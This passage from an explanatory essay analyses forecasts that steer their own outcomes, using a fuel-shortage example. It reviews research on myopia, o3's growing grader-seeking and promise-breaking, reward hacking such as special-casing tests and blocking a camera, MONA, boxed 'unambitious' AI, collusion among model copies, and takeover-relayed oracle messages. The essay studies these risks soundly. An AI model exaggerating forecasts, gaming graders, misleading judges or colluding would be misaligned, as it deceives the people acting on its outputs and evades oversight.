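Many models learn instead from historical records that their predictions never affected, so this training favours neither honest reporting nor score-seeking. Rubi and Johannes point out that it also doesn't determine whether a model will be myopic, because no prediction it made in training could make later questions easier. Nor does it determine whether a model that gets a chance to act after making a forecast will use that chance to make the forecast come true. They find it plausible that myopia would emerge by default, but know of no reliable way to produce it or test for it.

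Rubi and Johannes add that a myopic system might still steer across questions. Suppose many copies of the fuel forecaster reason alike and each answers a different question. One copy can't cause the others to help it, but if it shades its own answer to make their questions easier, that is evidence that they are doing the same for it. A system that chose its answers using such evidence might lose a little on each question by shading its answer but gain more from the other copies' help. They hope that training will produce systems that consider only what their answers cause, although past data can't distinguish those systems from ones that use this kind of evidence.

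Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence even though nobody deliberately trained it to:

- The model searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score. Designers might build in such a search, or the model might learn to do it.
- Something other than gradient descent selects between models. Developers may keep the best performers out of a large population, or customers may buy from whichever company has the best record.
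- The model learns only from historical data, then behaves differently once its predictions can change outcomes.
- Developers find a way to build powerful models that doesn't rely on gradients.

In the fuel case, competition between companies is the easiest of these to picture. A city that renews its contract with whichever supplier had the lower squared error selects for exaggeration, whether or not either supplier intended it. With only one forecast a day, however, noise would far outweigh the advantage, and for many years luck would mostly determine which supplier won.

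### The Predict-O-Matic debate

To choose forecasts for their effects, a model has to recognize that the forecast it is about to make is the one people will react to. People debated online in 2019 whether ordinary training would lead a model to recognize this, after the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about an imaginary prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. In response, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would be a "dualist" by default. Its picture of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic whose predictions seem to come true, but it would treat this object like any other. It would probably need special code to identify the object as itself.

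Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a model stores the same information twice if it makes predictions and also contains a description of a system making those predictions. Using one set of machinery for both would be simpler, and a model that did so would in effect have identified itself. John_Maxwell replied that a model doesn't automatically contain knowledge of its own workings, just as people don't understand brains merely by having one. Hubinger answered that people nevertheless have good models of themselves and know which actions are theirs.

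Lukas Finnveden thought training could produce the behaviour without such a preference for simplicity. If a model's predictions affect the data that training scores it on, a model that happens to find self-fulfilling predictions will be right more often, and training will select it. Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then left unchanged, probably wouldn't behave this way. The disagreement here is therefore about whether training continues on live results.

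Demski argued that a model could reach self-fulfilling predictions without searching for them. Suppose a person often does whatever the model predicts, as long as they can see how. The model's ordinary predictions then make this person's behaviour slightly more regular. The model learns the new regularities, especially which predictions worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point, though neither is searching for one. If the model can foresee this process, it may predict the end result from the start.

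The follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, accepts that a machine with no concept of itself could still end up at fixed points, and describes several routes. In one, the machine need only believe that some predictor, perhaps a rival's, is always right. It imagines that predictor announcing a shortage, works out how people would respond, and finds that the announcement no longer matches the result. It then keeps revising the announcement until the two agree. In another, operators keep asking the same question. If each new answer takes account of people's reaction to the last one, the answers may change until they settle.

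The participants mostly worried about fixed points, which are predictions that come true exactly as stated. Oesterheld and colleagues' results separate two problems that the participants treated as one. The first is that the processes described by Demski and in the follow-up post lead to accurate forecasts without ensuring a good outcome. The second is that a system that maximises its score would usually go past the fixed point and give an inaccurate forecast. So if training selects for score, as Finnveden suggests, there is no reason to expect it to stop at fixed points.

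Given enough forecasts, a calibration check would reveal that the fuel forecaster exaggerates, because shortages follow only about two thirds of its 77% forecasts. The check couldn't tell steering from ordinary overconfidence, though. With a two-hour fuel forecast, the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency is only one percentage point, which is easy to miss. In the bank example, a system that settles on the 90% fixed point would pass the check, because runs follow 90% of its forecasts.

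### Do current models seek their scores?

A language model could steer outcomes for the sake of its score only if it in some sense aimed for a high score. There is now direct evidence that reinforcement learning can push models towards this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

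Two copies of each version were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model writes code the way its users want, each copy should use the style its documents attribute to users. If it writes for the grader, each copy should use the style its documents attribute to the grader. Comparing the copies also rules out the possibility that the documents simply made one style more salient.

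Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the model's behavior changed little over training. The pattern extended to honesty in one test, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief affected the early version much less.

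To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training, so the method seems to detect what it is meant to. But the o3 results come from a single training run and are about code and promises. They make it more plausible that a model trained on live forecasts would aim for a high score, but they don't show that it would learn how its readers react or use that knowledge.

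A short-sighted system fits the evidence about score-seeking AI just as well as one with long-term plans, although much of the worry concerns long-term plans. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that pursue success in training or selection. Its standard example pursues only the reward in the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward, and so is close to the myopic predictor in the derivation above. Redwood Research considers such motives plausible because one simple goal works across every training task and needs no further reasoning about the distant future, but it also says that they are far from certain to arise.

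If the fuel system updates its forecast every hour but receives one score for the whole afternoon, all of that afternoon's forecasts belong to the same episode. An alarming forecast at noon can then make the four o'clock forecast easier to get right, so even a system that optimizes only for the current episode has an incentive to publish it. Scoring each forecast separately would remove this incentive, but not the incentive to influence the outcome each forecast predicts. A designer who wants a short-sighted forecaster therefore has to decide which forecasts share a score.

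Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems already do unintended things to score well, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It treats systems that forcibly secure the outcomes they want as a later risk that would require much greater capabilities. Steering through a forecast falls somewhere between the two. The system only has to give its readers a number, but they must act on it, and the system must roughly anticipate what they will do.

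There is no known report of a language model steering a real outcome to fit its own forecast. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because studies of score-seeking have looked at other tasks, and ordinary forecasting records would rarely reveal steering. The derivation suggests a test with simulated readers. If their response strength is 0.386 and the fixed point is 60%, a model that reports its honest estimate should settle at 60%, while one that maximises its squared-error score should settle near 77%.

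In the closest published result, Hudson trained models in a toy environment to advise a decision-maker. The models learned to manipulate the decision-maker's choice through their predictions when doing so increased their reward, and training them to compete against each other for accuracy could remove this behaviour.

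## Does a shorter scoring window remove influence, and at what cost?

One way to stop a system from steering an outcome is to score its forecast before anyone's reaction to it can affect the score. A city could do this by asking only about the next hour or so, or by still asking about 8 p.m. but scoring the answer soon after noon against a stand-in, such as a panel's opinion. Asking about nearer events works when outcomes respond slowly, but the forecasts then come too late to prevent what they predict. Early scoring allows longer forecasts, but many stand-ins respond to a forecast faster than the outcome does.

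### Resolved and open predictions

Rubi and Johannes discuss an oracle whose goals extend only a short time ahead. Its safety depends on whether its score at the end of each period counts only predictions that have resolved or also those still open.

Suppose the periods last 45 minutes, and at noon the fuel system makes one forecast for 12:45 and another for 8 p.m. If the score at 12:45 includes how likely the evening forecast seems at that point, an alarming evening forecast raises the score almost at once, because anyone who reads it can guess that drivers will rush to the pumps. A five-minute period would have the same problem, because the forecast seems more likely as soon as people read it, before anyone has bought any fuel.

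If only resolved predictions count, the system can gain only from what happens in the next 45 minutes, including whether older predictions resolve. If it had predicted last week that some station would run dry by the end of the month, it would gain from a station running dry before the period ended. The hope is that a period can be too short for the system to influence such events. But then the evening forecast doesn't count toward the system's score, so the system has no incentive to make it accurate. People could ask only about the next 45 minutes, unless they found a way to chain short forecasts into longer ones.

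For these reasons, Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about using short periods to get safe predictions. They think short periods might help with a different problem, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. They don't work out how short a period would need to be, or which questions would still be worth asking. Both depend on how fast people react and how fast their reactions take effect.

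### Long enough to prepare, too short to alter

Suppose drivers and the courier firm both take ten minutes to act on a forecast, and a purchase takes an hour to affect the chance of a shortage, as in the fuel model. At noon the city publishes a forecast for 12:45. The firm has its electric vans by 12:10. Drivers also reach the pumps at 12:10, but their purchases can't affect the chance of a shortage until 1:10, 25 minutes after the time the forecast covers. The forecast is therefore useful to the firm even though its response strength is zero.

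If the city scores each forecast at the time of the event, the horizon and the scoring window have the same length, *W*. Let *r* be the reaction time and *e* the effect lag. People have time to prepare if *W* is longer than *r*, and their reactions come too late to count if *W* is shorter than *r* + *e*. The useful interval is therefore

*r* < *W* < *r* + *e*,

which here runs from 10 to 70 minutes. The interval is as long as the effect lag. Weather forecasts have an effect lag that is in practice infinite, so any horizon longer than the reaction time will do. A click on a search result has a lag of zero, so there is no useful interval at all.

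Altering uses don't have a useful interval either, however slow the outcome is. Suppose a supplier takes 20 minutes to dispatch a tanker, which then takes 90 minutes to refill the stations. The supplier can prevent only shortages that are at least 110 minutes away, and a forecast that far ahead is scored after the tanker has refilled the stations. In general, an altering use needs a horizon of at least *r* + *e*, and a score that waits for the event has a window at least as long as the horizon. So the action that makes the forecast useful always has time to affect the score.

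A 45-minute forecast might still help the supplier. If the stations are likely to be dry at 12:45, they will probably still be dry at 2:00, and a tanker sent at once would shorten the shortage. The supplier would change a later outcome that this forecast's score doesn't cover.

In a real city, the courier's speed sets the lower limit of the interval, and the fastest reaction by anyone who can affect the outcome sets the upper limit. If the vans took 90 minutes to arrive, no window would be long enough to help the courier and short enough to exclude the drivers' reaction.

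The effect lag can also change from day to day. Emptying the stations usually takes ten thousand extra drivers, but when there are only 3,000 litres to spare, a hundred can do it, perhaps within minutes. The useful interval is therefore likely to be narrowest on days when a shortage is close, which is when people most want a forecast. A scoring window based on an ordinary day would be too long on those days.

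The courier may lose little from the shorter horizon. Acting on the noon forecast of 40% gained it £200. Suppose that 45 minutes before the event, the forecast is 90% on three such days in eight and 10% on the other five. If the firm waits and hires vans only on the 90% days, at a short-notice price of £350, it avoids an expected loss of £900 and so gains £550 on each of those days, or about £206 averaged over all eight. This fits what Millner and Heyen found for people who can adjust along the way. The firm would lose by waiting if late vans cost more than about £367 or if there were none left to hire, and a firm that needs a day to prepare would gain nothing from the 45-minute forecast.

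### What happens after the score is final

A short scoring window removes the forecaster's reward for causing a shortage, so a system that maximises its score gains nothing by exaggerating. But drivers who read a forecast for 12:45 may still empty the stations by three o'clock, so the system could cause a shortage by accident.

A forecast can also influence the next forecast's score. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) compares two timings for yes-or-no outcomes. In the standard case, a model is tested after people have adapted to it. In the delayed case, it is tested before they adapt, so it cannot affect its own test. But it affects the data for the next round, so a provider that wants low losses over many rounds still has a reason to influence that data.

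If the city publishes a new 45-minute forecast every 45 minutes, the noon forecast can't affect the outcome at 12:45 but can affect the one at 1:30. Short windows therefore work only if the system ignores its later scores, and rewarding each forecast separately doesn't guarantee that it will. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. Suppose instead that pressing the button takes away 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past the thousandth, it will do better on average by not pressing. A fuel system that couldn't tell whether it was answering the noon question or the 12:45 one might skew its answers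 for a similar reason.

### Stand-ins that react faster than the outcome

If the city needs more than 45 minutes' notice, it can keep the forecast for eight in the evening but score it early, for example at two o'clock, by how much fuel the stations have sold since noon. Each purchase counts as soon as the driver makes it, so the effect lag is zero. In the fuel model, 34% of the responsive drivers will have filled up by two. That is less than half of the 77% who could affect the real outcome by eight, but nearly twice the 19% who could affect a two-hour forecast of an actual shortage. Even if the city scored the forecast at 12:30, 10% of them would have time to affect the score. When fuel sales stand in for the real outcome, the influence disappears only if the window is shorter than the fastest driver's reaction time.

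Scoring the system against a stand-in that drivers can't affect avoids this problem, but it can make the forecast less accurate. On the day of the refinery strike, the correct published forecast was 60%, and the response strength over eight hours was 0.386. Without any forecast, the chance of a shortage would have been about 37%. Suppose the city scores the system against a measure of fuel supplies that reflects this 37% but not drivers' reactions. The system would then score best by stating 37%. Drivers' reactions to that forecast would raise the true chance to about 51%, so the forecast would be 14 percentage points too low. A system that steered the outcome to improve its squared-error score would state 77%, which is only about 10 points too high.

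The error arises because the score reflects conditions before people react, while the courier has to plan for conditions after they do. The mismatch can also run the other way. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model designed for the state people eventually settle into is not the best one while they are still adapting.

Forecasts could also be scored against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Researchers have developed ways to do this, mainly for questions whose answers nobody will ever observe. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes two of them, which have very different effects on the incentive to steer the outcome.

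*Surrogate scoring* builds a yes-or-no signal of the outcome from the forecasters' reports, estimates how often the signal is wrong, and corrects the score for those errors. Suppose the signal is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. A 30% forecast of a shortage normally gets a penalty of 0.49 if the shortage happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The corrected penalty is about 0.62 if the signal indicates a shortage and −0.04 if it doesn't. When a shortage happens, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.49 before rounding. When it doesn't, the average is 0.09. *Replication Markets* (2020) tested this method on forecasts of whether published research would replicate, including questions that would never resolve.

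The correction is designed to match the ordinary squared-error score on average. If the signal reflects the drivers' reaction just as the real outcome does, the correction also reproduces the incentive to exaggerate. Surrogate scoring also suits predictions about studies better than predictions about shortages, because whether a finding is real is already settled and some forecasters may have good evidence about it. When an evening shortage is about as likely as not, nobody can predict at noon whether it will happen and be right 80% of the time.

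*Proxy scoring* compares the forecast with an estimated probability instead, such as the average of other people's forecasts, adjusted away from 50%. With squared error, the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is the estimate. If a panel reads the noon forecast, allows for how drivers will react, and correctly estimates the resulting probability, then *y* equals *q*, and the penalty is the same (*p* − *q*)² that Boeken and colleagues wanted to estimate. On the day of the strike, the system would minimize its penalty by reporting 60%, and the city could calculate the score at a quarter past twelve.

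But this method is only as reliable as the panel. If the system has information the panel lacks, it scores best by ignoring that information and predicting the panel's estimate. A city with a panel good enough to score the system might not need the system, unless the panel was too slow or expensive to consult every day. Panel members may also copy the forecast they are supposed to check. If their estimate lies halfway between the true probability and the forecast, the penalty for a misreport falls to a quarter of its proper size. If they copy the forecast completely, every forecast gets a perfect score. Even a perfect panel would accept any fixed point, meaning any forecast that is accurate once published, including a 90% chance of a bank run.

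There is some evidence that people forecast well under scores like these. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2021 experiment on *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for matching the forecasts of another group. People scored this way were more accurate than people who were only asked for their beliefs. They were slightly less accurate than people scored with a proper scoring rule, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. The review describes the set-up as closer to proxy scoring than to true reciprocal scoring. The comparison did not test forecasts that can change their outcomes.

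### Scoring by a judge's approval

Instead of a panel supplying its own number, a judge could look at how the system arrived at its forecast and approve or reject the work before any driver has reacted. A training method from Google DeepMind uses this kind of early approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The overseer bases that approval on how useful they expect the action to be later.

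MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired plan of at least two steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model scored lower during training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training led a model to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, and MONA prevented this.

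The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the released results that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of runs.

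The grid game also has something like a useful interval. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed credit for rewards several steps ahead to do the task well. When it got credit for rewards too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, an intermediate horizon let it perform well without cheating.

How the overseer forms an opinion matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval came from letting a fixed copy of a model finish the task and scoring the result. The cheating came back because the model being trained learned to influence the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on what actually happens. For the fuel forecast, this means a judge could assess the evidence and reasoning at ten past twelve, but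 couldn't wait to see whether the stations ran dry. The system would then get no reward from the drivers' rush. But the city would also have to stop rewarding the system for matching real outcomes, which are what people usually use to judge a forecaster.

The main drawback is that a judge can't reward what the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled top players before they came to see it as brilliant. That move would have been hard to teach with MONA. It would be similarly hard to teach a model to make fuel forecasts that are right for reasons nobody can follow. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

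Replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one may reduce performance further. Heath trained a model to give the approval in the grid game. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. This small pilot used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training could explain much of the drop.

Early approval also gives the system a reason to mislead the judge. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a later trick, but the system can still gain by misleading the judge in a single step. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving the judge less information to reduce this risk, but also explains the drawback. If an AI plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI, the judge may be won over by reading the propaganda, but can't tell what the novel will do without reading it. Someone judging the fuel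 forecast faces the same choice over whether to read a vivid account of the refinery strike.

Consulting a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, may not protect the judge. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders may foresee that a trick will succeed and bet accordingly, without caring that it is a trick. Traders who expected a rush to the pumps would support an alarming forecast because it was going to come true.

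Unlike squared error, a judge can favor whichever of two accurate forecasts has better consequences. In the bank example, a judge who understood depositors could approve the 10% forecast and reject the 90% one. But a judge who approves forecasts for their consequences gives the system a reason to offer comforting numbers, even if they are inaccurate. The city would need to tell its judges how much priority to give accuracy over consequences.

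### Sealing the room until the scoring ends

Every method so far tries to settle the score before people can react. The alternative is to delay their reaction until the score is settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI writes messages on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

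The AI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door has opened. By then the episode's rewards are final, so influencing the outside world gains it nothing. Because the door delays every outside reaction until the scoring window has closed, this method works whether the episode lasts ten minutes or a week, and nobody has to measure a reaction time or an effect lag.

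Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in memory, where someone could later change them. The AI might infer that the number in memory is what counts, and try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would alter it. To prevent this, the design favours models of the world that use little memory during an episode. This assumes that modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with a strong enough memory penalty, the AI will probably eventually predict no benefit from affecting the outside world. The extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers some early evidence for the assumption. Across ten standard test environments, successful agents tended to use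 larger neural networks when the environment was larger. The algorithm itself needs far too much computation to run.

The room suits tasks that the operator can judge on the spot, such as constructing an argument or proposing a research plan. For example, the AI might suggest a new cancer treatment, which the operator would score before anyone outside the room tried it. This rewards the AI for being convincing, so its proposals will be correct only as far as the operator can tell a correct proposal from a merely convincing one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the AI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, which would help operators learn to spot mistakes.

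A sealed room doesn't suit forecasts that are scored against outside events. The operator can't see from inside whether the stations have run dry, and opening the door to find out ends the episode. The city could add a one-way line that brought in the stock figures at eight in the evening. The score would then be accurate and the forecast couldn't have influenced it, but nobody outside could read the forecast until the evening was over, too late for the courier to hire vans or the supplier to send a tanker. A forecast that stays secret until its score is final can't help anyone act before the event, so people would have to seal some forecasts and read others, perhaps choosing at random.

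The operator could also score the forecast at ten past twelve by how convincing it seemed, then open the door and publish it. People would have plenty of time to act on it, but the score would have all the weaknesses of a judge's approval.

The 2021 version includes a variant that does use outside events. At the end of each episode, the operator states how likely some event is, and the AI aims to make that probability as accurate as possible. The AI sees a growing log of how earlier events turned out. It predicts the rest of the log from past entries alone, as if its own actions had no effect on it, so it doesn't try to rig the results. It may still influence them, because once the door opens, the operator can act on what the AI has told him. The variant also needs the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues warn that without it, the AI would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator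 with something better at prediction.

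## Can long-range forecasts be built from short scoring windows?

A short scoring window normally limits a forecaster to questions about the near future. One way around this is to score each forecast against the same model's next forecast, and only the last one against the outcome. In *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Arun proposes doing this with AI models that care only about rewards they will receive soon.

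The proposal is meant to fix a failure that Arun illustrates with an imaginary model called Requiem. Its one-week and two-week forecasts are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat the best human forecasters. Its three-month election forecast has even more polished reasoning but soon proves wrong, including on points that the model should have been able to predict. In training, developers could check its answers against reality only if the questions resolved within about a month. Another model immediately graded its answers to questions that took longer to resolve, so Requiem learned to write long-range forecasts that impress a grader. It may well be able to predict the election, but its training didn't reward accuracy at that range.

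People also give less weight to late rewards. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers raising the reward to make up for the delay. Somebody who discounts the future at 10% a year would need about 1.35 times the reward for a three-year wait. This can't work for a model that gives no weight to rewards more than a month away, because a larger reward would still have no weight.

### An election forecast in four steps

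Arun's example is an election on 7 November:

1. On 7 August, developers ask the model what it will forecast on 7 September about what it will forecast on 7 October about the election.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They use the answer to score the August forecast.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score the September forecast.
4. On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

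The August forecast has a prediction horizon of three months but a scoring window of one month, because it is scored against the September forecast instead of the result.

The argument for expecting honest answers starts from the last forecast. In October, the model scores best by reporting its real probability. Suppose that in September it expects a debate to move the October forecast to 70% or 40%, with equal chances. Under squared error, its best prediction of the October forecast is the average, 55%, which is also its own probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model could detect that a later forecast would be wrong, the later model should detect it too and would have an incentive to correct it. Arun notes that this assumes the later model is at least as good at detecting the mistake.

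### The link to temporal-difference learning

Arun compares the proposal to *temporal-difference learning*, a family of reinforcement learning methods that use later estimates to correct earlier ones. If *V* is the estimate, the rule is

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *η*[*r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)],

where *η* is the learning rate, *r* is any reward received in between, and *γ* is how much the future counts. In the election chain, *r* is 0 and *γ* is 1. If the August forecast is 40%, the September forecast is 55% and the learning rate is 0.1, the August estimate becomes

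0.40 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.415.

The next time the model is in a similar position, it will start from 41.5%, even though nobody has voted yet.

The main difference is that temporal-difference learning teaches a system to make better estimates, while recursive forecasting is supposed to get a model to use abilities it already has. Arun hopes recursive forecasting might work fairly well before any training, as long as the model understands how developers will score it and believes them.

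A chain can also magnify a bias. Suppose the model makes every forecast three points too optimistic and takes this bias into account when predicting its own later forecasts. The October forecast is then three points too high. The September forecast predicts the October one and adds another three points, and by August the error is nine points. This linear growth assumes a squared-error score; Arun calculates that under a logarithmic score the bias would grow exponentially. Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly, because every step produces an error that developers can measure. But the measured error at each step is only three points, so the earliest forecast in a long chain could be badly wrong even though every step was nearly right.

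The model also has to minimize the penalty on each link separately. Suppose some news raises a candidate's chance from 50% to almost 100%. Honest forecasts would jump at once, for a penalty of about 0.5² = 0.25. A model that minimized its total penalty could instead move ten points at a time over five links, for a total of about 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, but its forecasts would lag behind the news. Arun says a model might also collude with its later copies to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this would be.

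### How the noon figure moves the two o'clock figure

In the fuel example, a chain gives the noon forecast a new way to influence its own score. On the day of the refinery strike, the correct published forecast was 60%, and the response strength over eight hours was 0.386. Suppose the city publishes the noon forecast, asks the system for a private forecast at two o'clock, and scores the noon forecast against the private one. The private forecast will average 60% if the noon forecast is 60%, and about 64% if the noon forecast is 70%.

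A two-hour forecast of an actual shortage has a response strength of only 0.095, since few drivers can affect the stations in time. But the two o'clock forecast moves by the full 0.386, because it already allows for everyone who will fill up later in the afternoon. A forecast made at five past twelve would move just as much, so adding more and shorter links doesn't reduce the influence.

Whether the system gains from this influence depends on how the city compares the two figures. If it uses the squared gap between them, a 60% forecast followed by another 60% forecast gets a perfect score even though the outcome is still uncertain. This removes most of the reward for exaggerating, but a little remains because forecasts closer to certainty tend to change less. The city could instead use the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what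 happened. To score a forecast against a later one, the city would average the penalties for the two possible outcomes, weighted by the later forecast's probabilities. On average this gives the same penalty as waiting until eight, so the incentive to exaggerate doesn't change.

The table shows the system's best noon report under each rule, assuming that a quarter of the uncertainty at noon usually clears up by 2 p.m.

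| Scoring rule | Best noon report, scored on the outcome | Best noon report, scored on the two o'clock forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 77% | 63% |
| Logarithmic | 72% | 72% |

Arun mentions both rules without choosing between them. For a forecast that people can act on, the squared gap looks much better. Using the temporal-difference update directly would be better still, because it moves the noon figure towards the two o'clock figure without rewarding the system for moving the later one. In this example, the forecast would settle at 60%.

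These figures assume that the two o'clock forecast stays private. If the city publishes it and scores it on the outcome by squared error, the forecast's response strength is about 0.326. With the fixed point still at 60%, the best two o'clock report is about 69%. The noon forecast then has to predict this exaggerated figure, so the exaggeration spreads to earlier forecasts. The city could avoid this by adding a last forecast at seven, because in the fuel model no purchase after seven can affect the stations by eight.

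### When the labs race because a forecast said they would

Even without exaggeration, a chain can produce an accurate forecast that causes harm. One of Arun's conditions for using the method is that the forecast should not substantially affect the result. In the example, a group of AI companies ask their forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new models over the next six months. The system predicts that competition will push most of them to speed up. Each company reads this, decides it can't slow down alone, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate mainly because the companies read it.

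Scoring the forecast every month would not have helped, because once the companies had started to race, each new forecast would have matched the one before. A forecast that they would all stay cautious might also have come true, but the scoring does not favour it. Arun says that self-fulfilling prophecies are a risk for any forecasting method, and that the problem may become much harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts.

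Arun's other conditions are about the reward and how people use the forecasts:

- Developers must control the reward until the end and be able to measure the real outcome. Without a true result at the last step, the forecasts would only have to agree with one another.
- Nobody should train another system to get favourable forecasts. That system could learn to tamper with whatever measurement settles the question.
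- The model must believe that developers will score it as promised. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good.

The first condition rules out some of the questions safety researchers would most like to ask. If a model predicts that hostile AI systems will control its reward after a takeover, the forecast about a takeover that maximizes its expected reward is whichever one those systems would reward. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover, or asking about earlier warning signs.

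### Passing messages backwards

A similar worry came up in *Contest*, a 2019 forum competition that offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. One entry used a counterfactual oracle, which developers score only when nobody reads its answer. In those cases, people would watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would have to predict that message.

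The participant added that people could use overlapping oracles as a "bucket brigade", with each message including what the next oracle had predicted. This could relay messages from decades ahead, even if each oracle looked only a week into the future. The participant thought this was a bad idea, because a hostile AI that came to power in the future could take over the last message and use it to get people to build it sooner.

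The participant first suggested never using one oracle within the prediction range of another, which would take worldwide coordination. After some discussion, they found a milder remedy in which everybody stops using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has its answer hidden for scoring. The oracle predicts what happens when its answer stays hidden, and in that case there are no other oracles' answers to pass on. At all other times, people can use oracles freely. A hostile AI that arose within the *N* days could still send a message back one step.

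The danger is speculative. As another participant pointed out, it requires an AI that would accept a worse outcome in its own world to influence a world where people did read the oracle's answer. A percentage can also hold far fewer instructions than a written message. But recursive forecasting can't use the remedy, because every step needs another forecast at the end of its window. If the August model can foresee that the October model will be corrupted, its best answer is to predict the corrupted forecast.

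### Paying people according to later forecasts

The idea of a chain is older than Arun's proposal. In the comments on *higher order forecasts*, a forum post about forecasts of other forecasts, one reader suggested forecasting 2050 by asking each year what the next year's forecast would be. Another replied that a busy prediction market already does this, since traders can buy now and sell when the price rises. They added that a chain wouldn't help in a market with few traders, because nobody has much reason to expect the next price to be right. A third reader warned that markets about markets are generally easier to manipulate than markets about facts.

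*Self-resolving markets* go further and don't use the outcome at all. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast in turn, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has some chance of closing. Most people's pay depends on how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast, while the last few get a flat fee. Because the design uses a logarithmic score, an early forecaster has a reason to push the final forecast towards certainty.

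Their solution is to put enough people with independent information between the two. The effect of a misleading report on the final forecast then shrinks exponentially, and they prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest. The proof assumes fully rational people who start from the same beliefs. It also concerns influence over the last forecaster's beliefs, whereas the fuel forecast changes the facts. If an alarming noon figure sends drivers to the pumps, independent witnesses will correctly report the queues it caused.

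The few experiments on self-resolving markets are mildly encouraging. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) expected traders to take the question at face value, despite the fear that they would ignore it and guess at one another's guesses, because the question is the one thing all traders have in common. Trading was similar in self-resolving and ordinary markets, but the experiment had only six participants. In a later experiment, reported in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy.

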